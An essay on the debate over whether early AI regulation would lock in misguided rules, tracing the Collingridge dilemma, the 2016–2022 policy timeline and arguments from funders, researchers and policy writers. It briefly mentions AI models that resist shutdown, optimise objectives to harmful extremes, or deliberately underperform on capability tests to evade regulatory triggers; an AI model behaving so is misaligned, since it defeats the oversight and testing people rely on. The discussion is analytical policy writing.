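# Fears that early AI regulation would lock in misguided rules and framings

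## What the fear was, and what AI policy looked like when it arose

Governments began to consider regulating artificial intelligence around 2016, when the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons both held inquiries on the subject. Some of the people most worried about AI's long-run dangers hoped lawmakers would wait. They expected that rules written before anyone understood the risks would address the wrong ones and remain in force after the risks were better understood. Others, some of them worried about the same dangers, answered that laws on AI would come anyway and that people who stayed away would leave others to write them. The European Union, several American states and New York City have since passed laws on AI, so part of the argument can now be checked.

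Premature regulation means binding rules that a government makes before anyone understands the risks or remedies well enough to tell good rules from bad. A premature rule does little damage if the legislature can fix it the following year. The damage comes from lock-in, where a rule, definition or institution has become so hard to change that it persists after people have recognised its faults. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones or make them harder.

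A framing is an account of what the problem is, and it shapes which remedies people consider. A legislator who sees AI as a discrimination problem looks to audits and civil rights law, while one who sees it as a product-safety problem looks to testing and liability. One who sees a contest between nations wants subsidies, and one who fears a catastrophe may want licences for the most powerful systems.

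### Four things a government can fix too early

Early observers of a technology often misjudge what a rule should govern, whether a product, a use or a kind of company. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman recalls in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studying the dangers of motor cars in 1906 worried chiefly about the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The Commission guessed badly, but the fear of lock-in was also that a bad guess would become a law nobody could change.

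Some legal definitions, which settle who and what a rule covers, arrived very early. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, report that the US Department of Transportation had already told Alphabet, Google's parent company, that its autonomous cars could count as drivers for legal purposes. Anyone who writes a later rule on driverless cars has to build on that answer or overturn it.

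Institutions bring their existing habits to the rules they enforce. A privacy regulator tends to look for misuse of personal data, and a product-safety agency for defective goods. Chesterman observes that AI regulation seems to follow the adoption of data-protection law in many jurisdictions. This would make sense if existing institutions extend their work to new subjects, though countries that care about privacy may also care about AI for the same reasons.

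The public framing of a problem can't be repealed like a law. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried about this framing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He thought publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media portrayals, which could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation".

The debate also uses two terms from ordinary politics. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. A large firm can profit even from a strict rule, such as one requiring an expensive licence that it can afford and a start-up can't. Preemption is when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject. It matters for lock-in because a federal statute that preempts state law replaces up to fifty experiments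 with one, so any mistake in it applies nationwide. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser cite a recent executive order in which President Trump sought to preempt state AI laws in the name of national competitiveness.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The reasoning behind both "too early" and "too late" is older than the debate over AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, an academic at Aston University in Birmingham, published *The Social Control of Technology*. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) reconstructs its argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In his account, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that the harm exists or is coming and can still change the technology to prevent it. Early on they can change the technology but don't know about the harm,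 and by the time they do know, change has become slow and expensive. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog or the consequences of leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were clear, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The legal article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why technologies become harder to change, which is that groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it as it spreads.

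Both sides can therefore cite Collingridge. Advocates of waiting can point to 1908, when any rule about cars would have been a guess, while advocates of acting can point to the later date, when society had already lost most of its power to choose by waiting. Those who want to act can also cite the "pacing problem", the scholarly name for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), scholars have seen this problem with generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

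In its familiar form, the dilemma concerns technologies that become hard to change. People who feared early AI regulation added the premise that laws become hard to change too. A legislature then risks being stuck with a bad rule if it acts early and with a bad technology if it waits. If laws were easy to change, early mistakes would be easy to fix, and the dilemma would favour acting soon and correcting often.

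Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser come close to dropping the premise that early rules get locked in. They call the choice between wrong-headed rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because it assumes that governments get only one chance to regulate, when they can amend their rules later. But they also concede that regulatory consensus is hard to reach, and that rules are therefore more likely to persist than to be reviewed, which weakens their argument considerably. The case they start from offers evidence for both sides. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, which suggests that the law was not locked in. Civil society groups that had worked hard for the Act then resisted reopening it, which shows how laws gain supporters with an interest in keeping them.

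Collingridge thought the dilemma had a way out. He distrusted attempts to predict a new technology's effects and advised making decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open and make experts less dogmatic. A lawmaker who followed him would presumably put a review date in the statute, leave numerical thresholds to a regulator who can revise them, and avoid relying on a single definition of AI.

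Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can tell in advance how much. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Without some ability to predict, a government can't tell how much to spend on flexibility, because the mistakes it is guarding against may turn out to be trivial. The same goes for statutes. A review clause leaves companies unsure what the rules will be in five years, and it gives every lobbyist a second chance to influence them. Croy's answer is that no technology is ever simply "early" or "late". Prediction improves gradually, and people in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than people in 1908 could say about the petrol one.

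Recent writers on AI divide along similar lines. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes avoiding the dilemma through agile regulation that adapts as understanding grows, or through early prediction of the futures a technology might produce. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that deliberate regulation can ease the dilemma because human decisions and institutions produce it.

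The severity of the dilemma also depends on the kind of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments have coped fairly well with new technologies whose risks worked through familiar mechanisms, such as a known pollutant from a new kind of factory. They have had more trouble where the mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was diffuse and hard to define. AI has each of these features to some degree.

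### Which risks, and which kind of rule

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm or a loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intent. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to develop an enormously destructive weapon. Karnofsky considered such risks serious enough to fund work on reducing them, but thought the AI systems of 2016 did not pose them.

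Present harms are injuries that AI already causes. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, includes an example from 2015, when the automatic labelling in Google's photo app reportedly classified images of black people as gorillas. A harms-focused law targets such injuries, above all in hiring, lending and housing. A large body of law already covers discrimination, so regulating biased hiring software takes much less foresight than regulating systems that don't exist yet.

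Rules can also be use-based, applying to what someone does with an AI system, or model-based, applying to the model itself. The EU AI Act has both kinds. It classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, however simple the software, because employment is on its list of sensitive fields. It also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, meaning models usable for many tasks, whatever their customers do with them.

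Use-based and model-based rules can each address either present harms or catastrophe. A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, for example, would be a use-based rule against catastrophe. But people often assume that use-based rules deal with present harms and model-based rules with catastrophe, and the politics has roughly followed that division.

### What existed, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, people called AI regulation premature for different reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation", and Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, thought it too early for any explicit AI policy. Brundage and Bryson, who quote both men, say such views usually rest on the immaturity of AI and the danger that clumsy policy would hold back its benefits. Karnofsky instead feared rules that would handle the risks badly, which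 a law could do without holding back the benefits.

Brundage and Bryson disagreed with those who wanted to postpone AI policy. They argued that AI already underpinned search, advertising and navigation, and that governments were already making AI policy without calling it that. They pointed to federal research funding, state rules on testing driverless cars and federal rules on drones, none of which was a law on AI as such. Patent, privacy and liability laws also shaped what companies built, though lawmakers had written them for other purposes.

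Governments mostly sided with those who wanted to postpone regulation. The White House held four workshops in 2016, one of them on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. In *Smart Regulations* (2016), the law firm Morgan Lewis summarised the replies as saying that existing regulation, adapted where necessary, would generally be enough. The National Science and Technology Council argued against broad regulation in the resulting White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and, as Chesterman recounts, favoured softening rules that raised costs or slowed innovation if that could be done without harming safety or fairness. It did recommend research on longer-term capabilities, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

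In Britain, Tania Mathias, the acting chair of the Commons committee, said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. But the Law Society had warned the committee that if Parliament left driverless cars to the courts, legal principles would develop only after something had gone wrong.

The main steps over the next six years were these:

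- April 2016: the EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that also covers decisions software makes about people without human involvement. It applies from May 2018.
- October 2016: the White House and Commons committee reports appear.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a national AI plan that looks to 2025 for its first AI laws.
- June 2018: the European Commission appoints a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, are voluntary.
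- September 2018: California passes a law against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes.
- May 2019: San Francisco bars its own departments from using facial recognition.
- August 2019: Illinois enacts its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act. Employers must tell applicants, and get their consent, before software analyses their recorded interviews.
- February 2020: the European Commission publishes a white paper that floats binding rules for high-risk uses.
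- January 2021: the US National AI Initiative Act becomes law. It coordinates federal research and puts no safety duties on developers.
- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act, with bans on a few uses and duties for high-risk ones.
- December 2021: New York City enacts Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.
- March 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
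- October 2022: the White House publishes a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has no legal force.

The binding American rules were narrow, and most dealt with a single practice. Neither the EU nor the United States had a broad AI statute in force at the end of 2022. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Colorado passed its law on high-risk systems the same year. The people who warned of lock-in in 2016 were therefore making predictions about laws that nobody had written yet.

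### Where the positions part

Five disagreements separate those who wanted to wait from those who wanted to engage:

1. How hard is it to change a law once it has passed? If legislatures amend AI statutes readily, the case for waiting loses most of its force.
2. Did the early laws aim at the wrong thing? Rules on hiring software could divert attention from the most capable models, or could give regulators practice that they later need.
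3. Did large companies gain? Rules might entrench the firms that can afford to comply with them, but large firms also spend heavily to stop rules from passing.
4. Did policymakers misread catastrophic risk? They could dismiss it as science fiction, or believe in it and conclude that their own country must build the technology first.
5. Did abstaining cost influence? Researchers who kept out of early lawmaking may have saved their credibility for a better moment, or may have arrived to find that other people had already settled the terms.

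## The case for waiting made by funders and strategists

Karnofsky brought up early regulation while explaining why Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make AI risk a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that within twenty years researchers would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He feared that by talking about the catastrophes such systems might cause, his organisation would help bring about bad laws.

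### Attention as the danger

Karnofsky reasoned that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, those people would have an incentive to attract as much attention as they could. He thought that by 2016 AI risk had received enough attention, some of it exaggerated, to make premature regulation "already a live risk".

Karnofsky expected early AI regulation to backfire because it might slow down AI systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. Neither harm depends on lock-in. A law that held back useful software for three years and then lapsed would still have done harm. His argument therefore holds even if legislatures can easily amend statutes, but it assumes the AI systems of 2016, so it won't apply indefinitely.

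He also worried that AI researchers who opposed regulation might turn against any discussion of risk if they came to see it as a route to regulation. Open Philanthropy needed those researchers, since much of its plan was to fund technical work on safety. It had asked for 35 conversations with researchers and held 25, and it met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, so it had goodwill to protect.

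The weakest part of this argument is the claim that alarmist press coverage would lead to laws. Karnofsky cites no bill that such coverage had prompted, and none of the main AI laws passed up to 2022 dealt with catastrophe. Restraint by people like him may have helped, but the American and British governments had little interest in broad AI laws then anyway.

He was still interested in funding institutions that would publish credible analysis of whether and when to regulate, even if that meant "simply making the case against such things for the foreseeable future". He closed the post with reservations about the whole programme, including that he and his advisers might be in an echo chamber and that planning for distant and poorly understood risks might be futile. The second would count against research as much as against law. He went ahead with the research because he thought a philanthropist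 should be willing to take major risks. He didn't think lawmakers should take the same risk, presumably because a failed law binds everyone, while a failed grant wastes only the donor's money.

### Ignorance and irreversibility

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, made a more general argument in September 2017. He was writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He reported a "wide consensus" among them that nobody should propose concrete AI policy prematurely, apart from a few safe recommendations.

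Flynn started from the premise that nobody knew whether intellectual property law should be tighter or looser for machine learning, whether a country should set up a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He thought ordinary political instincts were little help. He had heard thoughtful people offer at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad for the transition to advanced AI, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good for it. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive, and the people who made them were only exploring ideas.

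He also argued that path dependence makes policy mistakes hard to undo. Campaigners who have just lobbied a law through will struggle to pass its exact opposite, and governments can start an arms race much more easily than they can stop one. He therefore advised waiting until the overall picture was clear and then pushing hard.

Flynn thought governments could safely be given only three recommendations, or perhaps four:

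1. Fund research on AI safety.
2. Commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good.
3. Avoid arms races.
4. More tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good.

One reviewer of his draft flagged even this short list as potentially controversial. Miles Brundage, who together with Bryson had argued in 2016 against postponing AI policy, commented that detailed proposals were unlikely to hold up because so much was still unknown. Everyone "knew" that arms races were probably bad, he wrote, but there were many ways to avoid one and it was not yet possible to say which was best. He thought a big international project might leak information and politicise the subject, and that the alternative of governments subsidising existing developers that opened themselves to inspection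 had its own drawbacks.

Of the two examples of irreversibility, the arms race is more convincing, but it counts against policies that speed AI up, such as a national laboratory racing a rival's, and has little bearing on safety rules. The point about lobbying does apply to safety rules, but it concerns complete reversals. A legislature that finds it has set a threshold too low needs only to amend the law, which is a smaller change than passing the opposite one.

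Flynn wanted people to prepare while they waited. He thought the few with a rare talent for it should do what he called disentanglement research, which meant turning vague questions about advanced AI into ones that ordinary researchers could answer. Everyone else should build skills and reach positions of influence, especially in the US government, so that they could mobilise once the direction was clear. To help them decide how to prepare, he recommended the guide to AI policy careers from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. He also warned that the window for action might be very narrow, so the plan depends on the direction becoming clear in time.

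Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how much there was to disentangle. Some thought there were already plenty of concrete questions to work on, and that answering them might clarify more than abstract work on strategy. Flynn has since marked the piece "No longer endorsed", without saying which part he no longer agrees with.

### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, made its version of the argument in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). He discussed intermediate goals, such as a licensing law, that people pursue because they expect them to improve the long-run outcome. Besides the usual doubt about whether anyone can achieve a policy goal, he questioned whether achieving it would do good or harm. He called this sign uncertainty, after the plus or minus sign in front of the effect.

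One of his examples was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe. It might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to AI developers in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

The possibility of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. Muehlhauser describes a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the 40% instead splits into a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.25 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 10 units, or $100,000 per unit. The grant still does good on average, but a funder that wants a high return will probably turn it down.

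This gives the funder a reason to spend its money elsewhere, but it gives nobody a reason to oppose the law, because the same doubt would apply to a campaign against it. Muehlhauser's position was weaker in this respect than that of Karnofsky, who had thought in 2016 that regulation would probably do no good and might do harm.

Muehlhauser opened with a past success of the kind he hoped to fund. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, two American foundations had paid for a task force on the security of its nuclear weapons. Its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft the law that paid for dismantling more than 7,600 warheads. They were ready when the senators needed a bill. AI governance experts had no comparable proposal to offer because they couldn't agree on what a bill should do.

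In July 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and about whether a broadly superhuman system built with existing methods could be reliably aligned with human values. He suspected there was even less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the argument.

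That is a problem for the plan Flynn had set out four years before, because waiting helps only if it produces knowledge, and several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to produce it without much success. Muehlhauser's report also suggests that the "wide consensus" of 2017 may have been weaker than it seemed, since people who agree that they don't know what to do may otherwise agree only on waiting. These sources are also not fully independent, since both Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had commented on Flynn's draft.

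Muehlhauser still advised people to be patient and build credibility over many years of service, to be ready for an "AI crunch time" when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period, if it came this century, would most likely start between 2025 and 2060, so a graduate who took his advice in 2021 might have as little as about four years to become credible.

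Open Philanthropy then commissioned a poll of the field. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed knew about long-term AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what overall plan they had for managing transformative AI, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* announced the poll in March 2023 but gave no figures for any goal. Readers had to request the summary of results and accept rules on sharing it. The survey could therefore guide insiders but did little to show legislators or the public whether experts wanted regulation.

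The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was also out of date almost immediately, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. In a comment under the survey, one of the organisers regretted having run it before ChatGPT and the events that followed opened new opportunities for policy.

### From doubt to twelve proposals

A month after that announcement, the funder's leading doubter, Muehlhauser (2023), published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He offered the ideas as personal opinions. He recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which goals would help, and said much had changed since then.

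Most of the ideas concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and the chips that companies need to train them:

- Controls on models and chips: limit exports of frontier models, require security features on advanced chips, track those chips and license large clusters of them, and license the development of frontier models.
- Duties on developers: protect models from theft, submit them to safety tests that include an independent audit, report certain incidents, and face clearer liability for harm.
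- Public money: fund specific kinds of safety research, and fund defensive information security.
- Cooperation and emergencies: let developers work together on safety without breaking antitrust law, and create the means to shut down large training runs quickly.

Muehlhauser thought the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That alone doesn't resolve his earlier doubt about whether regulation would help. If a law might either lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, a worse catastrophe makes both possibilities matter more without showing whether the law would help or hurt on balance.

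The narrower target probably did more to change the calculation. In 2020 Muehlhauser had asked about "tighter regulation of AI technologies", which could cover almost any rule. His 2023 ideas apply to a few very large training runs, and the export controls address his earlier worry that powerful AI would end up in less careful countries. The ideas also build on the restrictions the United States placed on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, which he thought might be a necessary complement to some of them. If the United States had waited for a complete strategy before restricting chips, he would have had less to build on.

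He still wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could turn out to do more harm than good. He had already changed his mind about chip subsidies, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, since they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind again.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He objected that the rules on chips pointed towards a surveillance society for computers and would drive a lot of activity underground. In 2016, Karnofsky had raised the fear of driving research underground.

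By July 2023 *AI policy ideas*, a reading list largely concerned with existential risk, had collected many other lists of proposals, including one from Karnofsky on how major governments could help. Three months later its compiler noted that it was already missing a great deal. Experts also agreed on more than Muehlhauser's account of 2021 would suggest, at least about what companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts, with 50 statements about the conduct of leading AI developers. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, and 98% of them supported risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders. But the survey covered only companies, and it is easier to agree that a company should commission an audit than that a government should require one.

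In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Nick Marsh calls near-term AI policy confusing apart from two recommendations. He writes that some proposals look great at first but fail when he traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Most of the group's staff tentatively agree with him.

### What the argument rules out besides law

The funders and strategists argued against regulation while funding research and training people. Some of the premises they used against regulation also apply to research and training.

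| Premise | What it is about | Does it also count against research and training? |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI does more good than harm | The technology of 2016 | No |
| Strict rules push research underground or abroad | Law | No |
| Publicity provokes bad rules and alienates AI researchers | Politics | Yes, when the research attracts attention |
| Laws are hard to reverse | Law | Only weakly, since a funder can stop giving |
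| Nobody knows which goals would help | Ignorance | Yes, in part |
| Waiting will bring clarity | Ignorance | No, it is a reason to pay for research |

Research looked like the safe choice. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for the subject, said the funder's strategy was to build up fields of experts. He thought the worst case for technical work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their operators intend, was that the problems turned out easier than expected, and "that seems pretty good".

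Even funding safety research, the first item on Flynn's short list of safe recommendations, could do harm. People who learn to make AI systems reliable may also help make them more capable, and according to Muehlhauser, nobody agreed on whether faster progress was good. In his 2023 list, he also warned that if a government defines safety research too loosely, its funding can widen the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them.

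Training people in strategy raises the same problem with attention that worried Karnofsky. Dewey feared that governments and companies would race, or even come into conflict, once they noticed how much power advanced AI might give them. Experts who advise governments on transformative AI can hardly avoid pointing out that power. Dewey admitted that the funder wasn't sure how to build this field. He also said that nobody can run several experiments on the long-run course of civilisation, so the funder would track how its fields grew instead. Growth is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether a larger field makes the outcome better.

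Ignorance alone therefore can't explain why the funders held back on law but went ahead with everything else. The difference must come from the premises about law, mainly the claim that a statute is much harder to undo than a grant. If that claim fails, the case for waiting rests mostly on Karnofsky's point that the AI systems of 2016 posed little danger.

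## The case for waiting made by technical researchers

Technical researchers also advised against broad AI laws, mostly for technical reasons. Some thought AI covered too many different things for one set of rules. Others thought nobody could write a sound safety rule before learning how to make an advanced system safe. People in AI safety also worried about what officials would do once they heard how powerful AI might become.

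### One law for many technologies

Stanford University convened 17 experts, most of them computer scientists, for its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In September 2016 they reported on how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. They agreed that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI isn't any one thing, has no clear definition, and poses very different risks in different fields. For example, a rule general enough to cover both software that could miss a tumour on an X-ray and software that could fly a drone into an aeroplane wouldn't give either manufacturer much guidance.

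The panel still wanted rules, and it expected each industry to need its own for software that contains AI. American agencies already regulated some AI according to its use, with the Food and Drug Administration covering medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration covering drones. The panel also wanted technical experts at every level of government, since officials without technical expertise might block a useful product or rely on a company's claims and approve a dangerous one.

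AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, the closing part of the report, draws on a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France led to a "compliance mentality", in which companies tried to avoid fines but did little else to protect privacy. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there took more responsibility. The panel hoped this approach would work the same way for AI, though five countries' experience with privacy is weak evidence that it would.

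The panel itself noticed a weakness in regulating industry by industry. Programmers build software from shared components, and the panel thought it infeasible to hold every component's developer to the strictest standards but unwise to let unregulated components into safety-critical systems. General-purpose models make this harder, since a hospital, a bank and a school may all use software built on the same model. If the model has a flaw, each industry's regulator sees only part of the problem.

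Brundage and Bryson replied to the complaint about definitions that ambiguity had hardly slowed the field down. But a statute needs clearer definitions than a science does, because a company has to know whether it is breaking the law. They define intelligence as the capacity to respond appropriately to changes and opportunities in one's environment, which would arguably cover a thermostat. A better reply is that a legislature can often avoid defining AI at all. It can write a use-based rule on hiring that covers any software, or regulate companies that spend more than a certain sum on training models. The objection is strong against a single code for everything called AI, but much weaker against laws of those two kinds.

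Brundage and Bryson agreed with the panel about expertise, pointing out that the Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating unexpectedly because of their control systems. To coordinate policy, they suggested a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, adapting a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who also sat on the Stanford panel. Opposing general AI regulation evidently did not rule out supporting a general AI agency.

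### Rules for machines that nobody had built

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was much more worried about catastrophe than the Stanford panel was, but it gave similar advice in its 2016 submission to a White House inquiry. "We recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", MIRI wrote, citing experts' uncertainty about the future of AI and the good that AI could do in the near term.

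MIRI could already describe the danger in general terms. It quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who said that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad. For example, a system that schedules deliveries purely for speed would not account for the effects on drivers or neighbours.

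The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) couldn't say when AI systems would become dangerously capable or what they would look like. They might be autonomous agents, decision-support systems spread widely across society, or teams of people and machines. MIRI therefore recommended technical research on three problems: giving a system the goals its operators intend, making it pursue them reliably, and keeping errors from becoming disasters. The third problem included designing an AI that people can shut down and that has no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown. Nobody knew how to build such an AI in 2016, so developers could not have complied with a law requiring it.

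This was also the common view among people working on AI safety, according to Freitas-Groff's *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He had asked on his blog whether AI safety efforts should include public outreach. One answer was that nobody knew how to program AI to be safe, so there was little to ask governments for. Another was that regulation might constrain careful developers and give careless ones an advantage. A third compared working on AI safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900.

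The comparison with 1900 supports waiting less than it seems to. No government then could have designed a sensible carbon tax, but one could have paid for careful long-term measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. The continuous modern record began only in 1958. Freitas-Groff had a related doubt, since he thought governments could already work on coordination between the main developers or on lethal autonomous weapons, and that the institutions they built in the process might be useful later.

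Readers of Muehlhauser's 2021 account of the field's uncertainty had a similar argument online. One commenter wanted people to understand AI before locking in governance, since AI that turned out to be good mainly at tutoring would need quite different rules from AI that was good mainly at war. The commenter admitted to knowing less than usual about the subject, so the remark is better evidence of how widely the idea had spread than of expert opinion. Another participant answered that early regulation was harder but not obviously doomed, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering well before they knew all the details. The commenter replied that those biologists had already worked with the technique. On that account, governments can regulate a technology before it is fully understood, but only after somebody has hands-on experience with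 it.

### What Jack Clark learned from GPT-2

Some of the best evidence for waiting comes from Jack Clark, who helped make predictions about dangerous AI and later checked them. He worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI at first released only part of the model, warning that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

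Five years later, Clark (2024), in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*, found that all of this had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later. He also thought it had mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably churning out low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed. OpenAI had imagined what an organisation as skilled as itself might do with the model, but few such organisations exist, and misuse became common only when simple interfaces let ordinary people do it.

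Clark also compared the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2024. An outside estimate put the 2019 cost at about $50,000, which he doubled to be conservative. He put the 2024 cost at $250 and doubled that too, which made the model 200 times cheaper to train. He concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. This is a strong argument against laws meant to keep a particular level of capability out of circulation for good, but a much weaker one against duties on whichever models are the most capable at the time, since those duties would have stopped applying to GPT-2 long before 2024.

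His larger fear was that "Policy is a ratchet". He argued that governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they get today is the least they will have in future. He had come to disagree with proposals for licensing AI developers, a temporary worldwide halt to AI development, and new agencies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged reactor building in the United States. He preferred a few policies that would be good in any future, above all having governments monitor AI's effects and measure its capabilities.

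By then Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI company that a licensing law would presumably have covered, so he was not a neutral judge of licences. He also conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. His review shows that forecasters are bad at timing, so although OpenAI was too early about GPT-2, the next forecasters could be too late.

### Ball and Leicht on the wrong target

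Two policy writers, neither of them an alignment researcher, have since extended the argument. Anton Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* in 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He was glad the moratorium had failed but doubted that anyone knew enough to write a comprehensive law. He thought the drafters of the EU AI Act had repeatedly written rules for the technology of the day, first for particular applications and then for general-purpose models, with thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

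Leicht doesn't expect governments to get reliable warning of the next change. Chip purchases are a poor signal, because the same chips serve almost any method. Effects on jobs and growth may show up too late, since a system that falls just short of transforming the economy might need only a small improvement to do so. If a legislature passed rules now that applied only once AI reached a stated level of ability, he thinks the trigger would be either too vague to be fair or so specific that developers could game it, for instance by having a model deliberately underperform on the test. He does favour reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, outside testing and more expertise in government. He is less confident about liability, because courts can assign blame for an ordinary product more easily than for an AI agent that acts on its own.

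Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made his case to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90%, so he isn't against early rules because he expects little from AI. He thinks they could fix three mistakes in place:

- The wrong problem: a law might guard against rogue AI when the greater danger is a company so rich that nobody can check its power. Ball imagines OpenAI with a market value of $50 trillion.
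- The wrong tools: he thinks thresholds based on training compute will age badly, and would rather regulate the companies themselves.
- The wrong institutions: AI interests might capture the body that a law sets up.

He also fears that regulation could hurt open-source AI, which might spread power more widely, though he allows that open source may turn out to be terrible. This reflects his point about uncertainty, which applies to his own list too. If nobody knows whether the main danger is rogue AI or concentrated power, leaving companies alone may also be a bet on the wrong problem.

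Ball would start with measures that nobody is likely to regret, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen their orders. A criminal could get round a screen for sequences of more than 50 units by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them, so he would add monitoring for outbreaks and accept that several imperfect defences are the best anyone can do. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. That wait of about a year is fine if the next jump in AI ability also leaves a year to respond.

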